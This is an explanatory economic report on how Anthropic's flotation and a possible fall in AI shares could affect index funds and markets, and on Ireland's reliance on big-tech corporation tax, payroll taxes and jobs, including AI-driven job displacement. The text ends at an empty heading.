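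Suppose such a fund has €95 million of savers' money and copies an index made up of a bank worth €500 billion, a drug maker worth €300 billion and a retailer worth €150 billion. An AI company then floats, and €50 billion of its shares enter the index, bringing the total to €1,000 billion. Those shares make up 5 per cent of the index, so the fund has to put 5 per cent of its money into them. Unless savers are paying in more, it can raise that money only by selling some of what it already owns.

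| Company | Held before | Held after | What the fund does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | €50.00 million | €47.50 million | sells €2.50 million |
| Drug maker | €30.00 million | €28.50 million | sells €1.50 million |
| Retailer | €15.00 million | €14.25 million | sells €0.75 million |
| AI company | nothing | €4.75 million | buys €4.75 million |

The fund sells shares in the bank, the drug maker and the retailer although nothing has changed at any of them. If index funds together owned a fifth of the three older companies, they would sell €9.5 billion of those shares and buy almost a fifth of the AI company's shares, whatever the price. Other traders know the date in advance, so they can buy the AI company's shares early and sell them to the funds for more. Savers in index funds may end up paying extra as a result.

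Index funds, however, pay the €9.5 billion to the people who sell them the AI shares, and those people can spend it on the shares that the funds are selling, so the funds' purchases don't take money out of the market. The money that leaves investors' hands is the €50 billion they paid the AI company at the flotation, if all the shares were new. Some of this would have come from bank deposits or new savings, and some from selling other shares, which is the only part that pushes other share prices down.

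More shares usually become tradable later, because founders, employees and early investors commonly agree not to sell for some months after a flotation. Many indices count only the shares that the public can trade, so when these shareholders become free to sell, the company's weight in the index rises and the funds have to buy more. If the AI company's tradable shares rose from €50 billion to €250 billion, it would make up about 21 per cent of the index, and the fund in the example would have to sell another €15 million of its other holdings. Anthropic floated only about a twentieth of its shares, so the later sales could matter much more to index funds than the flotation.

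How soon this happens depends on each index's rules. Some providers admit a very large newcomer within weeks. Others have traditionally wanted a longer trading history or a record of profits, and a company with a reported loss of $104 billion could wait a long time to join their indices.

Index funds do not usually start a fall in prices. If the AI company's shares halved, its weight in the index would shrink along with the fund's holding, so the fund would not need to sell any. But when frightened savers take their money out, the fund has to sell a little of everything, including its shares in the bank and the retailer. A loss that began with AI shares then spreads to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

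On 19 November, Anthropic's shares rose and the rest of the market fell. Index funds are unlikely to have caused this, because companies do not normally enter an index on their first day of trading. Some investors may have sold other technology shares to buy Anthropic's, but the sums were modest, since even $118 billion is well under 1 per cent of the value of all US shares. Oreskovic described an AI boom that was already in difficulty, after a change of leadership at Nvidia and growing public opposition to data centres.

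The European Central Bank was also concerned that a surge of flotations can shift risk to less experienced retail investors, meaning ordinary people who invest their own savings (Kitson, 2026, *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash*). Before a flotation, a company's shareholders are mostly its founders and staff, specialist funds and other companies. Afterwards anyone can buy shares, and people with index funds may become shareholders without having decided to. If Anthropic's market value fell to its private valuation in May plus the money it raised in the flotation, someone who had bought at the first day's close would lose about 40 per cent, while an investor from the May round would roughly break even.

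### Does a wave of flotations mean that shares are overpriced?

Two days after Anthropic's debut, The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026) suggested that the recent surge in new shares could point to overpriced markets. The European Central Bank had similarly noted that such surges often come when a market is close to its peak. The argument is that owners know more about their company than outsiders do and prefer to sell shares when outsiders will overpay, so buyers should be wary when many owners sell at once.

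Some research supports this. In *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000), the economists Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler studied how US companies raised money between 1928 and 1997. The stock market tended to do badly in the year after companies relied unusually heavily on selling shares instead of bonds. Baker and Wurgler concluded that companies had been selling shares when the market as a whole was too expensive.

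Their measure does not give an obvious warning for 2026, however, because it depends on the proportion of shares to debt, and AI companies were issuing huge amounts of both. SpaceX and Anthropic raised about $155 billion between them by floating, less than a quarter of the Federal Reserve's $680 billion figure for advanced-computing debt. A full calculation would have to include every share and bond that US companies sold in the year, but AI companies, at least, were relying mainly on debt.

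Paul Schultz (2003) raised a more general problem in *Pseudo Market Timing and the Long-Run Underperformance of IPOs*. Suppose that no company can predict the market, but more of them float when prices rise because the terms are better. Flotations will then increase for as long as the market rises and be most numerous just before it falls. In hindsight, the owners will seem to have picked the right moment. Nobody could have used the pattern to identify the peak at the time, because earlier increases in flotations looked the same and the market kept rising after them.

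The dotcom years are a good example. The busiest year of the 1990s for US flotations was 1996, according to records kept by Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida. The S&P 500 then roughly doubled before it peaked in March 2000. An investor who sold because of the 1996 flotations would have been more than three years early. The amount of money raised was a better guide, since it was highest in 1999 and 2000.

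Companies also float for reasons that have little to do with overpricing. *Rational IPO Waves* (Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, 2005) showed that flotations can bunch together when investors expect higher profits or will accept lower returns, even if every share is correctly priced. Anthropic needed money for computing on a scale that private investors might have struggled to finance for much longer, and its revenue had grown thirteenfold in a year. A company in that position might well float even in an ordinary market.

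Even the first day's rise is weaker evidence of a mania than it looks. By Ritter's figures, the average US flotation since 1980 has gained a little under 20 per cent on its first day, so Anthropic's 17 per cent was ordinary. In 1999 the average was about 70 per cent. Anthropic could probably also have charged more, since it sold shares at $83 that were trading at $97 a day later. It gave up roughly $14 billion by doing so, which one would not expect if its owners were trying to raise as much as possible from a bubble.

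Two record-breaking flotations in six months are decent evidence that investors were paying high prices for AI companies, as the valuations already showed, but they are little help in predicting when those prices might fall.

### Anthropic in Ireland

Anthropic has followed older technology companies to Ireland. It has an office in Dublin, and its European customers sign their contracts with Anthropic Ireland Limited. But it has less weight in the Irish economy than those companies do. Anthropic could owe Irish tax despite the group's enormous loss, because Ireland taxes the profits of the Irish company. Even so, the group took in only $2.5 billion worldwide in the first nine months of 2025, so it cannot have contributed much to the corporation tax on which the State had come to rely by then. Anthropic is also only five years old and has had far less time than Google or Microsoft to hire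 people in Ireland.

If Anthropic's shares collapsed, the direct loss to Ireland would therefore be small. The larger effect would come if Anthropic could no longer pay for the computing it had ordered, because several of its suppliers are major employers and taxpayers in Ireland. The flotation makes that less likely for now, because Anthropic keeps the money it raised even if its shares collapse.

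## How much of Ireland's tax revenue depends on Big Tech?

Corporation tax from technology companies probably provides about a tenth of Ireland's tax revenue, or slightly more. Apple and Microsoft pay most of it. Neither publishes how much of its Irish profit comes from AI, but the amount is likely to be small for Apple, which mainly sells phones.

### The size of the receipts

Companies paid €32.9 billion in Irish corporation tax in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to *Corporation Tax*, an annual analysis by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. The analysis excludes a one-off €1.7 billion in back tax that the State also received from Apple, which had lost a long dispute with the European Commission.

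All taxes brought in €106 billion, according to Revenue's *Headline Results 2025*, so corporation tax made up almost a third. Income tax raised slightly more, at €36.6 billion, and value added tax (VAT) raised €22.9 billion. Corporation tax's share was only 4 per cent in 1984, according to Cronin's conference slides, *Corporation tax* (2026), which describe Ireland's present reliance on the tax as very high by international standards.

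The government's October 2026 budget forecast that corporation tax receipts would rise from €34.1 billion in 2026 to €39.1 billion in 2027, according to *Irish Economy and Public Finances* (2026), a bulletin from the NTMA, the agency that manages the State's debt. November is the largest month for receipts because companies whose accounting year ends in December pay their second instalment then. In November 2026, the month of the Central Bank's warning, the State collected €10.8 billion, up from €10.0 billion a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) linked the strong result to better-than-expected earnings in the technology sector.

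A single month's receipts can be misleading. McNally (2026) reported in *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early* that September corporation tax receipts rose from €1.8 billion in 2025 to €4.9 billion in 2026 because multinationals paid early. The Department of Finance lowered its near-term forecast as a result.

### Who pays

More than 84,000 companies paid corporation tax in 2025, but ten corporate groups paid 59 per cent of it. Foreign-owned multinationals as a whole paid 87 per cent. In 2008, the ten largest groups paid 32 per cent, according to Cronin's figures.

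New disclosure rules in the US and the EU have made it possible to name the largest payers. The *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026) from the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the independent body that assesses the government's budgets, discusses them under the heading "a three-company story". The drug maker Eli Lilly paid about €5.8 billion in 2025, or 18 per cent of the total. Microsoft paid about €5.6 billion in the year to June 2026, and its share over two years was 17 per cent. Apple's ordinary payment is harder to establish because its published figure includes the back tax. The council estimates that the three companies together paid almost half of the 2025 total, which implies that Apple paid something over a tenth.

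The ranking of Ireland's largest corporation taxpayers changes quickly. In 2024 Apple paid about €5.8 billion, Microsoft €4.8 billion and Eli Lilly only €2.2 billion, according to The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50% of State’s* (2026). Apple and Microsoft's combined share of corporation tax then fell from almost 40 per cent to roughly 30 per cent in a year, mostly because Eli Lilly sold so many weight-loss drugs.

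Revenue also divides the receipts by sector:

| Sector | Corporation tax in 2025 | Share | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals and chemicals | €7.3 billion | 22% | +€3.2 billion |
| Information and communication | €7.0 billion | 21% | +€0.8 billion |
| Finance and insurance | €4.8 billion | 15% | +€0.8 billion |
| Wholesale and retail | €4.2 billion | 13% | +€0.5 billion |
| Computer manufacturing | €2.6 billion | 8% | −€1.7 billion |
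| Professional and scientific services | €2.2 billion | 7% | +€1.3 billion |
| Administrative services, including aircraft leasing | €2.0 billion | 6% | +€0.1 billion |
| Everything else | €2.8 billion | 8% | −€0.2 billion |

The information and communication sector and computer manufacturing together paid €9.6 billion, or 29 per cent of corporation tax. This probably understates technology's share. In 2024 the two sectors paid €10.5 billion, yet Apple and Microsoft alone paid about €10.6 billion, and Google, Meta and many others also pay tax in Ireland, so some technology companies must be classified under other sectors. For example, a subsidiary that buys and resells devices may count as a wholesaler. Adding all of wholesale and retail would bring the technology share to 42 per cent, but that would include supermarkets. A share between 30 and 40 per cent seems reasonable and is the basis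 for the estimate of a tenth of all tax. That estimate excludes the income tax that technology workers pay.

### Why Ireland taxes American profits

A US technology group typically has an Irish subsidiary that sells to customers across Europe and often beyond. When a German manufacturer pays for software, the Irish subsidiary may receive the money. Tax law treats the subsidiary as separate from its parent and requires the two to charge each other the prices that unrelated companies would agree. Ireland taxes the subsidiary's profit.

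How much profit Ireland can tax depends largely on who owns the intellectual property, which includes software code, patents and brands. When the US parent owns the software, the Irish subsidiary has to pay for the right to sell it, and most of the profit goes to the US. The subsidiary keeps the profit if it owns the rights itself. Many groups have moved such rights to Ireland over the past decade, which is a large part of why a country of about five and a half million people can tax profits from sales to hundreds of millions.

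The subsidiary often buys the rights from another company in the same group. Ireland lets it deduct the price from its taxable profit over a number of years, through capital allowances. Suppose an Irish subsidiary pays €60 billion for software rights and deducts €4 billion a year for fifteen years. If it makes a trading profit of €10 billion a year, it pays tax on €6 billion. At the standard Irish rate of 12.5 per cent, the annual tax is €750 million instead of €1.25 billion.

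For rights bought since October 2017, these deductions and the interest on money borrowed to buy the rights cannot together exceed 80 per cent of the income from the trade that uses the rights. The subsidiary can carry any excess forward to later years. By the end of 2024, companies had accumulated €111 billion of these unused allowances. Companies that claimed the allowances still paid €12.8 billion in corporation tax in 2025, more than a third of the total.

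Ireland taxes companies' trading profits at 12.5 per cent and most of their other income, such as rent, at 25 per cent. Under an international agreement, groups with worldwide revenue above €750 million have also had to pay at least 15 per cent since 2024. Ireland kept its 12.5 per cent rate and charges these groups a top-up tax. On a trading profit of €100 million, such a group would owe €12.5 million in ordinary corporation tax and €2.5 million in top-up tax if both taxes measured profit in the same way. In practice the measures differ, because the minimum tax starts from the profit in the group's accounts.

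The first top-up tax payments were not due until mid-2026 (The Irish Times, 2025). Simon Harris, the Minister for Finance, expects the tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 but €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Part of the increase forecast for 2027 is therefore due to timing and will not recur.

### Windfall corporation tax

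A group could move its software rights out of Ireland without closing an office or dismissing anyone, and the State could lose hundreds of millions of euro a year. Official bodies therefore try to estimate how much corporation tax has a solid basis in the Irish economy, and treat the rest as windfall corporation tax, which may not last.

Companies do not report windfall profits separately on their tax returns, so estimating the windfall requires a judgement about how much corporation tax an economy like Ireland's would normally produce. Economists usually measure the size of that economy by modified gross national income, which removes much of the distortion caused by multinationals. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council put this income at €334 billion in 2025 and windfall corporation tax receipts, which it calls "potentially transitory", at €18.4 billion. The remaining corporation tax receipts,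 about €14.5 billion or 4.3 per cent of modified gross national income, are more dependable.

A small change in that percentage makes a large difference to the estimated windfall. Assuming that dependable receipts are 5 per cent of national income gives a windfall of €16.2 billion for 2025, while assuming 4 per cent gives €19.5 billion. Reasonable people can choose different percentages, because Ireland has hosted multinationals for decades and some of their profits clearly come from work there.

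Estimates also differ because forecasts of total receipts change. A year in advance, the Department of Finance estimated a 2026 windfall of about €18.7 billion, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report November 2025* (2025). The council's own estimate in August 2026 was €20.0 billion. Two months later, the budget forecast a surplus of €6.7 billion with the windfall and a deficit of €12.1 billion without it, which implies a windfall of €18.8 billion. For 2027, the budget's implied windfall is higher than the council's estimate rather than lower, at €22.9 billion compared with €21.3 billion. The timing of the top-up payments probably explains much of that reversal, since a payment that moves from December to January counts toward the next year's windfall.

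More than half of Irish corporation tax is therefore windfall by any of these estimates. This is not the amount that AI has put at risk, because the windfall includes much of the tax on Eli Lilly's drugs. It is also not a forecast of what the State will lose. Official bodies have worried about these receipts for years, and the receipts have kept growing.

### From share prices to tax receipts

Ireland taxes profits, so a fall in AI shares reduces corporation tax only if Irish profits fall too. Only income tax on share awards responds directly to the share price. In December 2025 Conor O'Toole, an economist at the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI), a Dublin think tank, told The Irish Times (2025) that the AI risk was larger for Ireland than for other economies outside the US. According to the Irish Examiner's *ESRI* report on the same commentary, corporation tax and technology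 jobs could suffer if the companies' investment did not pay off. That warning depends on the return on investment, not directly on share prices. Share prices can fall because investors have realised that the investment will not pay off, but they can also fall for other reasons and make the investment harder to fund.

#### Share awards: immediately

Many technology companies pay part of their employees' wages in shares. A company typically promises a fixed number of shares, which the employee receives in stages over several years. Ireland taxes the shares as income, based on their price on the day the employee receives them. The employer deducts the tax through payroll.

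Take an employee with a salary of €100,000 who is due to receive 400 shares. At December 2026 rates, deductions take 52.35 per cent of each extra euro of income at that level: 40 per cent in income tax, 8 per cent under the Universal Social Charge (a second tax on income) and 4.35 per cent in social insurance.

| | Shares at €100 | Shares at €50 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the award | €40,000 | €20,000 |
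| Tax and social insurance | €20,940 | €10,470 |
| Left for the employee | €19,060 | €9,530 |

The State loses €10,470 in the month of the award, slightly more than the employee does. If the price falls a week after the employee receives the shares, the State keeps the full €20,940 and the employee bears the whole loss.

The total tax from staff shares is probably modest compared with corporation tax. The ten largest corporate groups paid their Irish staff about €5.1 billion in 2025. If a fifth of that had been in shares, which is only an assumption, halving the share price would have cost the State about €270 million in a year. Employers can also make up for a lower price by awarding more shares later, although a company short of money may prefer not to.

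#### Cloud services and chips: months to two years

AI developers pay for much of their computing with investors' money. If their shares fell and they could not raise more, they would buy less from cloud providers, which would order fewer chips. Other businesses might also postpone AI projects or let software subscriptions lapse. The effect would build over months as contracts ended, and more slowly where customers had committed to several years.

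Ireland would have taxed only some of those lost profits. When a Californian AI developer buys computing from a US cloud company, most of the profit probably belongs to the cloud company's US operations. Irish tax receipts depend more on sales to businesses and consumers outside the US, including in Europe. Ireland is also less exposed to chips than to software. Intel makes chips in County Kildare, but no chip designer is among the three largest taxpayers.

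If a tech group cut investment, its Irish profits could even rise for a time. Irish subsidiaries often pay part of their group's research costs, so they would have less to deduct if the group spent less on developing AI. A US parent that wrote off a data centre in Texas would report a lower profit to its shareholders, but its Irish subsidiary could not normally deduct that loss.

#### Weaker spending in general: a year or more

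A large fall in US shares would make many American households poorer, and they would probably spend less. Companies that lost sales might then cut advertising and delay replacing computers. This would reduce the profits of Apple, Google and Meta, even though their products had nothing to do with the original disappointment.

Department of Finance research also suggests that demand in Ireland would fall if US stock markets plunged, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland faces lower employment and weaker growth if AI bubble bursts* (2026). The State would then collect less VAT and income tax as well as less corporation tax.

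#### Moves of intellectual property: years

Groups plan these moves over years and usually make them because tax rules have changed. A lower share price could still influence the decision, because Ireland charges 12.5 per cent on the gain in an asset's value when a company moves it out of the country. If software rights had gained €40 billion in value, the charge would be €5 billion. If the gain had shrunk to €10 billion, the charge would be €1.25 billion.

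Rights that stay in Ireland could also produce less tax. If a subsidiary bought AI software when prices were high, its allowances are based on that price. They do not shrink if the software earns less than the group had hoped, so they offset a larger share of the profit, up to the 80 per cent limit.

This route is the least likely to follow directly from a fall in AI shares, but it could do the most lasting damage, because a group that has moved its rights elsewhere has little reason to return. A cloud business, by contrast, can win back its customers after a bad year.

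### A large taxpayer loses a third of its profit

A group with a taxable Irish profit of €40 billion a year would owe €5 billion at 12.5 per cent and another €1 billion as top-up, slightly more in total than Microsoft pays. If its taxable profit fell by a third to €26.7 billion, it would owe €4 billion. The State would lose €2 billion, which is about 6 per cent of the corporation tax forecast for 2026, or 2 per cent of all tax.

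The State would not notice the loss at once. A large company can pay half of the previous year's ordinary tax as its first instalment. By the second instalment, it must have paid 90 per cent of what it owes for the current year. For a company whose year ends in December, the payments would be as follows:

| Payment | Normal year | Year of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| June | €2.50 billion | €2.50 billion |
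| November | €2.00 billion | €0.50 billion |
| September of the next year | €0.50 billion | €0.33 billion |
| Top-up, more than a year after the year ends | €1.00 billion | €0.67 billion |
| Total | €6.00 billion | €4.00 billion |

Three-quarters of the loss comes in November, about a month after the government presents its budget for the next year. A company that foresaw the fall could pay less in June, which would give the Department of Finance an earlier warning. The strong receipts of November 2026 are therefore good evidence about profits in 2026, but they are little help in predicting what companies will pay if AI spending weakens in 2027.

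The loss is larger if the fall of a third is in trading profit before capital allowances are deducted. Suppose the same group has a trading profit of €60 billion and deducts €20 billion in allowances, leaving €40 billion of taxable profit. If its trading profit falls to €40 billion, it still deducts €20 billion, so its taxable profit halves to €20 billion. Its ordinary corporation tax falls from €5 billion to €2.5 billion, although the top-up might recover part of the difference.

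### The taxpayers with least to lose

Eli Lilly would suffer least of the three largest taxpayers if companies cut their spending on AI. People would keep buying its weight-loss and diabetes medicines, and the active ingredient is made in Ireland. Most of the €7.3 billion in tax that pharmaceutical and chemical companies pay also depends little on AI spending. A cut would affect aircraft leasing companies and Irish retailers mainly if it caused a wider recession.

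Apple depends relatively little on AI investment. It was not among the eight companies whose off-balance-sheet commitments the European Central Bank added up, and it earns most of its money from devices and the services people use on them. A recession would hurt it more than a shortage of money for data centres. Google and Meta have invested heavily in AI, but their Irish profits depend mostly on advertising.

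Among the very large Irish taxpayers, Microsoft has the profits that depend most on AI demand, but its Office subscriptions and ordinary cloud storage would continue to bring in money if that demand fell. In early 2026 the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council considered both of the largest technology taxpayers to be performing strongly, The Irish Times reported. The Council also warned that unsuccessful products, tighter regulation or a change of leadership could sharply reduce their profits, even without a fall in AI shares.

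Pharmaceutical tax revenue is also vulnerable. By Cronin's figures, corporation tax from the sector fell from €5.5 billion in 2022 to €4.1 billion in 2024 as Pfizer's sales of Covid products declined. Total corporation tax still rose by about a quarter over the same period because other companies paid more. Growing drug sales might similarly offset a fall in tax from technology companies. But Eli Lilly's exports in early 2025 included goods shipped ahead of expected US tariffs, and Cronin lists lower US drug prices, expiring patents and Chinese competition among the risks to the sector.

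## How many Irish jobs depend on Big Tech?

Foreign-owned technology companies employ about 130,000 people in Ireland, between 4 and 5 per cent of workers. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta probably employ about 25,000 of them, based on round figures the companies gave in the mid-2020s. Adding jobs that depend on technology companies' spending might bring the total to about 8 per cent of Irish employment.

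### Wide and narrow counts

Ireland had 2,884,100 people at work in the third quarter of 2026, according to the *Labour Force Survey Quarter 3 2026* from the Central Statistics Office (CSO). The share who work for multinationals ranges from about 1 per cent to almost a quarter, depending on which companies one includes.

| Group | Jobs | Date | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-owned multinationals in all industries | 672,766 | 2024 | 23.3% |
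| Client companies of IDA Ireland | 312,468 | 2025 | 10.8% |
| US companies among those clients | 218,567 | 2025 | 7.6% |
| Information and communication, Irish and foreign employers | about 169,000 | early 2026 | 5.9% |
| Foreign-owned information, communication and computer services | 109,300 | 2025 | 3.8% |
| Ten largest corporation taxpayers | about 39,000 | average since 2021 | 1.4% |
| Foreign-owned makers of computers and electronics | 20,856 | 2025 | 0.7% |

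The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. The broadest count, from the CSO's *Business in Ireland 2024* (2026), includes supermarket chains such as Tesco and Lidl. IDA Ireland, the State agency that attracts foreign investment, counts only jobs at companies it supports, many of which make medicines or medical devices. The total for these companies comes from its *Annual Report 2025*, and the figure for the US companies among them comes from the Irish Examiner's *IDA client companies commit to more than 10,400 new jobs* (2026).

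Figures for the information and communication sector are more relevant, but they include Irish broadcasters and phone companies and leave out factories such as Intel's. The Department of Enterprise's *Annual Employment Survey 2025*, a census of companies that State agencies support, has the most suitable figures for foreign technology employers. Adding its figures for computer services and electronics manufacturing gives the 130,000. That total covers only permanent, full-time jobs and excludes people who moderate content or guard offices for a contractor.

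### Pay and income tax

Brian Cronin, an economist at the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, studied what the State collects from multinationals besides corporation tax. His paper, *More than corporation tax* (2026), put average pay at the ten largest corporation taxpayers at €119,000 in 2025, more than three times the national average. This overstates the gap because the national figure includes many jobs that lasted only part of the year. The CSO's *Employment Trends in Ireland* (2026) gives average earnings of €1,065 a week in early 2026, or about €55,000 a year, so the true ratio is probably nearer two to one.

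At these ten companies, some of which are drug makers, payroll taxes equal about 45 per cent of pay, compared with 36 per cent nationally. Cronin counts income tax, the Universal Social Charge, and both employee and employer social insurance as payroll taxes. The ten companies' payroll taxes came to €2.3 billion in 2025, about 4 per cent of the national total.

Foreign-owned companies in manufacturing, technology and finance provided about 10 per cent of jobs in 2024 but contributed 18 per cent of payroll taxes and VAT, up from 11 per cent in 2017. Cronin does not give a separate figure for technology. If all 130,000 technology workers earned as much as staff at the ten largest taxpayers, they would account for about 12 per cent of payroll taxes. If they earned €80,000 on average and 40 per cent went in tax, their share would be about 7 per cent.

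Pay is higher still at the largest technology companies. Cronin estimated from several companies' accounts that a typical company spends about €160,000 per employee on pay, including shares, which produces about €80,000 in payroll taxes. At that rate, the 25,000 people at the five best-known companies would generate about €2 billion a year in payroll taxes.

Cronin expects payroll taxes to be steadier than corporation tax, because multinationals with long-standing investments in Ireland are unlikely to shrink quickly. A company whose profit falls by a third owes much less corporation tax that year, but it may keep nearly all its staff.

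### How one job supports another

Multinationals hire Irish lawyers, builders, caterers and cleaners, and their employees spend part of their pay in restaurants, crèches and shops. IDA Ireland's *Overall Performance* reports that the agency's client companies spent over €40 billion in 2024 on payroll, Irish materials and Irish services, and another €12.8 billion on capital projects.

Suppose 100 technology workers each spend €30,000 a year at local businesses, which need €75,000 in annual sales for each person they employ. The workers' spending, €3 million in total, supports 40 jobs. If their employer also spends €3 million a year on local suppliers that need similar sales per employee, that spending supports about another 40. Money spent on a German car or a holiday in Spain supports very few Irish jobs.

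In the example, each technology job leads to 0.8 extra jobs. IDA Ireland has long used the same ratio as a rule of thumb, saying that ten jobs created by foreign investment lead to about eight more elsewhere. At that ratio, 130,000 technology jobs would lead to roughly 104,000 others.

Some economists have found much larger effects. Enrico Moretti's *Local Multipliers* (2010) compared US cities between 1980 and 2000 and found that each additional manufacturing job led to 1.6 jobs in local services, or about five if the job was in high-technology manufacturing. A city might gain both factories and restaurants because it was a pleasant place to live, so Moretti used only the factory growth predicted by each city's existing industries and their growth nationwide.

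Moretti's high-technology estimate would be a poor guide to Ireland. Five local jobs for each of the 130,000 would be 650,000, more than a fifth of all Irish employment. US cities can attract workers from the rest of a large country, and many can build homes faster than Dublin. When unemployment is low and housing is scarce, a new café may have to hire its staff from an older one, so total employment rises by less than the number of people the new café hires.

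Housing also makes the effect of job losses in Dublin harder to predict. Dublin city and county have 138,928 permanent jobs in foreign-owned companies that State agencies support, two-thirds more than in 2016. Highly paid staff compete with everyone else for homes. If many of them left, restaurants and landlords would lose income, but lower rents might help other employers recruit.

In a severe but imaginable case, foreign technology companies would cut a tenth of their staff, or 13,000 jobs. At IDA Ireland's ratio, about 10,400 other jobs would also be lost. If none of these people found other work or emigrated, unemployment would rise from 5.0 to 5.7 per cent. The State would lose up to €700 million a year in payroll taxes from the technology workers, well below the €2 billion of corporation tax it could lose if one very large taxpayer's profit fell by a third.

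### Hiring and redundancies in 2025 and 2026

Technology employment in Ireland has stopped growing, but it is less clear that it has fallen much. Foreign-owned companies had 69,370 permanent jobs in information, communication and computer services in 2016 and 113,240 in 2022. By 2024 the number had fallen to 109,043. In 2025 it rose by only 257, as the companies added 6,219 jobs and cut 5,962.

The CSO's household survey produced much worse figures. RTÉ's *Increase in unemployment amid drop in tech jobs* (2026) reports that employment in information and communication fell by 20,300, or 10.7 per cent, in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Computer programming and consultancy accounted for 16,200 of that fall. The Irish Times' *Unemployment rate hits four-year high in latest CSO Labour Force Survey* (2025) reports that employment in the sector had already fallen by 8,000 in the year to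 the third quarter of 2025.

However, a fall of a tenth looks too large. The survey covers 32,500 households, and only about one worker in seventeen works in this sector, so the survey's figures for it can be erratic. Conall Mac Coille, chief economist at Bank of Ireland, thought the results for early 2026 too noisy to justify a new forecast. The survey found no growth in total employment over that year, but by the third quarter it showed annual growth of 2.1 per cent. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council said in August that technology employment had largely levelled off over the previous year.

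The CSO's *Labour Force Survey Quarter 2 2026* found the largest fall in a different sector: professional, scientific and technical activities, which lost 17,100 jobs. Most of those jobs were in architecture, engineering and technical testing. Weak demand for white-collar workers may therefore extend beyond technology companies.

Young people have fared worse. The employment rate for those aged 15 to 24 fell from 46.7 to 45.2 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In October, youth unemployment was 11.5 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for the whole workforce, according to The Irish Times' *Irish unemployment remains near historic low of 4.8%* (2026). But many people this age are students who work part-time in shops and restaurants, so the figures are a poor guide to how computer science graduates are doing.

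McNamara argued in *Irish jobs market cooling as firms pull back on hiring* that Irish firms in late 2025 were hiring cautiously but mostly not dismissing people. This hurts graduates most, because a company that stops recruiting can shrink as people leave, without announcing redundancies.

### Why technology companies cut jobs

#### A fall in the share price

A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by issuing new shares, and shareholders may press managers to cut costs. It also makes employees' share awards worth less, so some may leave.

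Falling share prices explain little of the stall in Irish technology employment in 2025, when technology shares were rising to record highs. Job cuts after a fall in shares, like those of 2022 and 2023, were still mainly a future risk in November 2026, because US shares had only recently fallen.

#### Paying for AI investment

Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs worldwide in 2025, but the savings were too small to pay for its data centres. If each job had cost $250,000 a year, the cuts would have saved $3.75 billion a year, less than 5 per cent of the $80 billion Microsoft had planned to invest in the year to June 2025.

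Job cuts can still help reassure investors that a company is controlling its costs, and they matter more now that most hyperscalers spend more cash than they bring in. The pressure to save on wages to help pay for data centres is strongest while the AI boom lasts. It would ease if companies stopped building them, although they might then cut jobs because sales were weak.

#### Replacement by AI

In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, a software company with a large office in Dublin, said that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. His claim deserves some caution because Salesforce sells AI agents and benefits from saying they work well. By contrast, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the 14,000 job cuts that Amazon announced in October 2025 to the company's culture and layers of management,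 and said that neither money nor AI was the main reason.

Stronger evidence comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen compared occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, even after the economists allowed for company-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. This fits the idea that AI can do a beginner's tasks before it can do an experienced person's job.

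The Irish evidence is mixed. Programmers and consultants made up most of the reported fall in early 2026, which is consistent with AI replacing them. But foreign-owned computer programming companies had added 152 permanent jobs in 2025. Kate English, chief economist at Deloitte Ireland, told RTÉ it was too soon to say whether AI was responsible, citing higher energy costs and economic uncertainty as complications. AI agents have become much more capable since most of these data were collected, so the effects could be larger in 2027 even if they were small in 2025.

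### Which Irish jobs could AI affect?

*Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe?*, published by the Departments of Finance and Enterprise in June 2024, used an International Monetary Fund method to score each occupation by how much its tasks overlap with what AI can do. It then assessed whether AI is more likely to help workers or take over their work. For example, a surgeon's tasks might overlap substantially with AI's abilities, but patients and the law still require a person to take responsibility.

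The departments found that about 63 per cent of Irish employment was in occupations with high exposure to AI. About 30 per cent was in occupations where replacement was the greater danger, equivalent to over 850,000 jobs today. This is not a forecast of redundancies, because the method measures whether AI could do the tasks and leaves out what it would cost and how quickly employers would adopt it. The method also relies on judgements about AI made several years ago, when AI agents could do much less.

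### Harm from success and from failure

AI's disruption of work, which Makhlouf mentioned in November 2026, could affect far more people than the failure of AI companies. Such a failure would first threaten the 130,000 jobs in foreign technology companies and the businesses that supply them, while successful AI could also replace staff in banks, law firms and government offices.

Ireland's technology workers are exposed in both cases. Many US companies run European sales and customer support from Dublin, and AI agents can increasingly do this work. A company might therefore employ fewer people in Ireland even as its Irish profits grow.

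Tax on higher profits would not fully replace the payroll taxes lost if AI took over jobs. For example, a job paying €119,000 produces about €53,500 a year in payroll taxes. If AI replaced the employee, the employer would save roughly €132,000, including its own social insurance contribution. Even if AI cost nothing and the whole saving became Irish profit, corporation tax at 15 per cent would bring in only about €20,000. The State would be over €33,000 a year worse off until the employee found another job.

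Success could also create work, because cheaper software might lead businesses to commission more of it, and companies need people to install and supervise AI systems. Cronin thinks Ireland could gain overall if it manages the change in skills well, but he warns that AI could displace some highly paid jobs.

### Where new jobs may come from

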